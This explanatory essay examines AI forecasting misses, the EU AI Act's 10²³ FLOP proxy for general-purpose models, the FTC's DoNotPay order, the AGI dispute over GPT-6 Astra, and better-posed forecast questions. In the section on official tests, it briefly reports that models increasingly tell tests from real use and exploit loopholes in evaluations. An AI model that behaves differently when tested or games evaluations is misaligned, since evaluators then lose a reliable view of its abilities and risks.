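Careful forecasters have badly underestimated some AI progress. In 2022 the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. The institute later checked four AI predictions, covering competition mathematics, academic knowledge, reading comprehension and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%.

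The olympiad forecast was the clearest miss. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. But the same general progress in language models drove all four results, so they are weaker evidence about the forecasters' skill than four unrelated surprises would be.

In a separate 2025 study, the institute asked experts when AI would match teams of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The typical expert expected this after 2030, but a model had already done it. This mistake mattered for policy, because the same experts thought this capability would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%.

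Other predictions were far too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent public forecasts, of which five had been settled by September 2026. Only one came true, and it was the olympiad gold medal. The four failures were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by about 2021;
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
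- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

The site picks the most publicized predictions, so one success in five isn't a typical expert's record. Some of the failures were also only partial. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions that September, so his prediction came true about a year late in at least one company.

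These examples are too few to establish a pattern, but the two groups seem to have made different mistakes. The tournament's forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on defined tests, while Hinton and Altman overestimated how soon it would replace people at work or join them. Reading scans is only one task in a radiologist's job, and a machine can become very good at it while hospitals still need someone to do the rest.

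Forecasters have also used the Turing test to predict when AGI will arrive. In October 2025, the median forecast from 41 people on Metaculus was that AGI would be developed 1.33 years after an AI passed the "silver" Turing test. If GPT-4.5's result of March 2025 counted as a pass, that forecast would put AGI in about July 2026. The forecasters may have had a stricter test in mind, but the short interval suggests they thought a machine that could talk like a person would soon be able to do almost everything else.

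### Language as a legal sign of generality

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as documenting how a model works and summarising its training data. The Act defines these models by their "significant generality" and their ability to do a wide range of tasks competently, which leaves companies to work out how general and competent a model must be to qualify.

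In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that use a simpler indicator. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic steps of arithmetic) and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains that the Commission thought a precise definition impossible because models have so many possible abilities and uses.

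The Commission based its limit of 10²³ FLOP on the Act's remark that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data, should count as general. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this rule, a model with a billion parameters would reach the limit after training on about 17 trillion tokens. According to the law firm Freshfields, a draft had set the limit at 10²² FLOP, so the final version covers fewer models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the final limit and another 126 that might be.

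The European Commission's guidelines give language more weight than any other model output, on the grounds that a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. This reasoning resembles the inference from good conversation to general capability. But the Commission doesn't count a large model that only transcribes speech, and its *General FAQ* says that a model below the limit can still count if it is general and competent enough. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* adds that the guidelines aren't binding, since the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

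A legal proxy like this can be reasonable even though it measures ability poorly. A company can estimate its training compute before it builds a model, so it knows early which duties to expect. An official can check the figure without arguing about which tasks matter. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer might make a model pass a Turing test for publicity, or fail a test of generality to avoid legal duties.

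Whether the proxy is adequate also depends on the consequences of a mistake. If the Commission wrongly classifies a narrow model as general, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork or argues for an exception, but nobody has to trust the model as a result. The proxy would be a very bad basis for deciding whether a hospital could rely on a model's advice, because neither 10²³ operations nor fluent sentences show that the advice is right. The proxy will also need revision as developers learn to build capable models with less compute.

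### The untested robot lawyer

US regulators rejected a similar inference when DoNotPay used it to sell a subscription service, which it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company said the service could draft "ironclad" demand letters, write contracts and small-claims complaints, and challenge speeding tickets.

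The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. It also alleged that the company hadn't employed lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features (FTC, 2025). In January 2025, the commissioners voted 5–0 to approve a final order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Under the order, DoNotPay also may not claim that the service works as well as a human lawyer without adequate proof. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

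The case doesn't establish how good the service was. The main charge in the FTC's *DoNotPay letters to commenters* (2025) is that the company made "unsubstantiated claims", which could still be true. A letter can have the right layout and a lawyer's tone but cite the wrong law, and the customers least able to notice are those who can't afford a lawyer. By requiring evidence from the company, the FTC put the burden of testing on the party that could most easily do it.

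The European Commission and the FTC had good reasons to treat language differently as evidence. The Commission used it to decide whose models need closer attention, where a false alarm does fairly little harm. The FTC had to judge a promise that customers would act on.

### Official tests and the "AGI era"

Even a company that tests its product may learn less than it hopes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results of tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability.

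Test results can overstate or understate what a system will do in practice. A system may do well on an exam with clearly defined questions but badly in an office where tasks are less clear. Users may also get far more from it than evaluators did by combining it with tools the evaluators never tried. The same experts warn policymakers of an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may choose measures that don't work, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may come first. A government can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand which result would make it act.

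Without such an agreement, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra led to a dispute over whether AGI had arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, from October 2026, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Independent researchers and benchmark creators responded that Astra's record scores depended on heavy optimisation of its prompts and did not show general intelligence. Outside evaluators also complained that OpenAI's testing was opaque.

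The critics' objection is serious if OpenAI tuned the prompts to particular benchmarks, since the same prompts might not help with other work, but it is much weaker if ordinary users can benefit from the prompts too. It doesn't apply to the computer-checked proofs by OpenAI's models, which are correct whatever prompts produced them.

Other results could support either side. Astra can finish some tasks that take a person a working week, but it completed only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. Someone who defines AGI by a system's best work might agree with Brockman, while someone who expects AGI to handle nearly any remote job would not. Brockman gave no criterion for settling the disagreement. Metaculus could not count his remark as a developer's "credible statement" either, because he didn't say that Astra meets the four criteria.

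*How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that would come closer to doing so. A judge gives an AI and a skilled professional several days of work to do through a computer, without revealing the tasks in advance. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the professional. The test keeps the best feature of Turing's game, the judge's freedom to ask for anything, but doesn't require the AI to seem human.

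### Rewriting "passes the Turing test"

Suppose a labour ministry is deciding whether to spend €40 million on retraining people who do office work from home. It has seen a forecast that an AI has an 85% chance of passing the Turing test before 2029. The ministry expects the retraining to avoid €160 million in costs if AI becomes able to do most of this work, so the programme is worth funding if the chance of that is above 40/160, or 25%.

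The ministry can't tell from the forecast whether the chance is above 25%, because the forecast leaves out how closely passing the Turing test is linked to being able to do the work. Suppose an AI that can't pass the test would have a 5% chance of being able to do the work. If an AI that passes would have a 20% chance, the overall chance is 0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 5%, or about 18%, and the ministry shouldn't fund the programme. If an AI that passes would have a 60% chance, the overall chance is about 52%, and it should.

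The ministry could instead ask forecasters this: "In a test in October 2028, will an AI system complete at least 80% as many remote office jobs as qualified workers do?" It would publish the rules at the same time:

- **Jobs.** The national statistics office draws 300 jobs at random from those that employers paid remote workers to do in the previous three months. It keeps them secret until the test. Some of them require the worker to question a client or join a meeting.
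- **Entrant.** The ministry chooses one publicly available system and its set-up before the draw. The system gets one attempt at each job, for no more than a worker's pay.
- **Comparison.** A qualified worker who hasn't seen the job before does it too, with the same deadline.
- **Grading.** Three people experienced in that kind of work decide whether a client should accept each result, without knowing who produced it. The majority decides, and cheating counts as failure.
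- **Cancellation.** The ministry pays for the test and sets the date in advance. If it cancels the test, the question has no answer and nobody's forecast counts.

If graders accept 255 of the workers' 300 results, the system needs 204 accepted results to reach the target. A system with a long-run success rate of 60% on such jobs has about a 1% chance of reaching it, and a system with a rate of 75% has about a 99% chance. Between those rates the outcome is less certain, so the ministry should publish the full result as well as whether the system passed.

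A pass still wouldn't prove that jobs will disappear, since employers may be slow to change and some may want more work done rather than fewer workers. The ministry should adjust the €160 million to account for this. But a forecast of 15% or 45% on this question would now directly help it decide whether to start retraining, and everyone would know by the end of 2028 whether the system had met the target.

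A bank regulator worried about impostors would need a different question, because seeming human is the ability that matters for that purpose. The regulator could still test imitation, but with bank staff as the judges. With the banks' consent, it could have AI systems and real customers telephone staff during ordinary shifts, and count how many false callers gain access to a test account. It should also count how many genuine customers the staff turn away, because staff could stop every impostor by refusing everyone.
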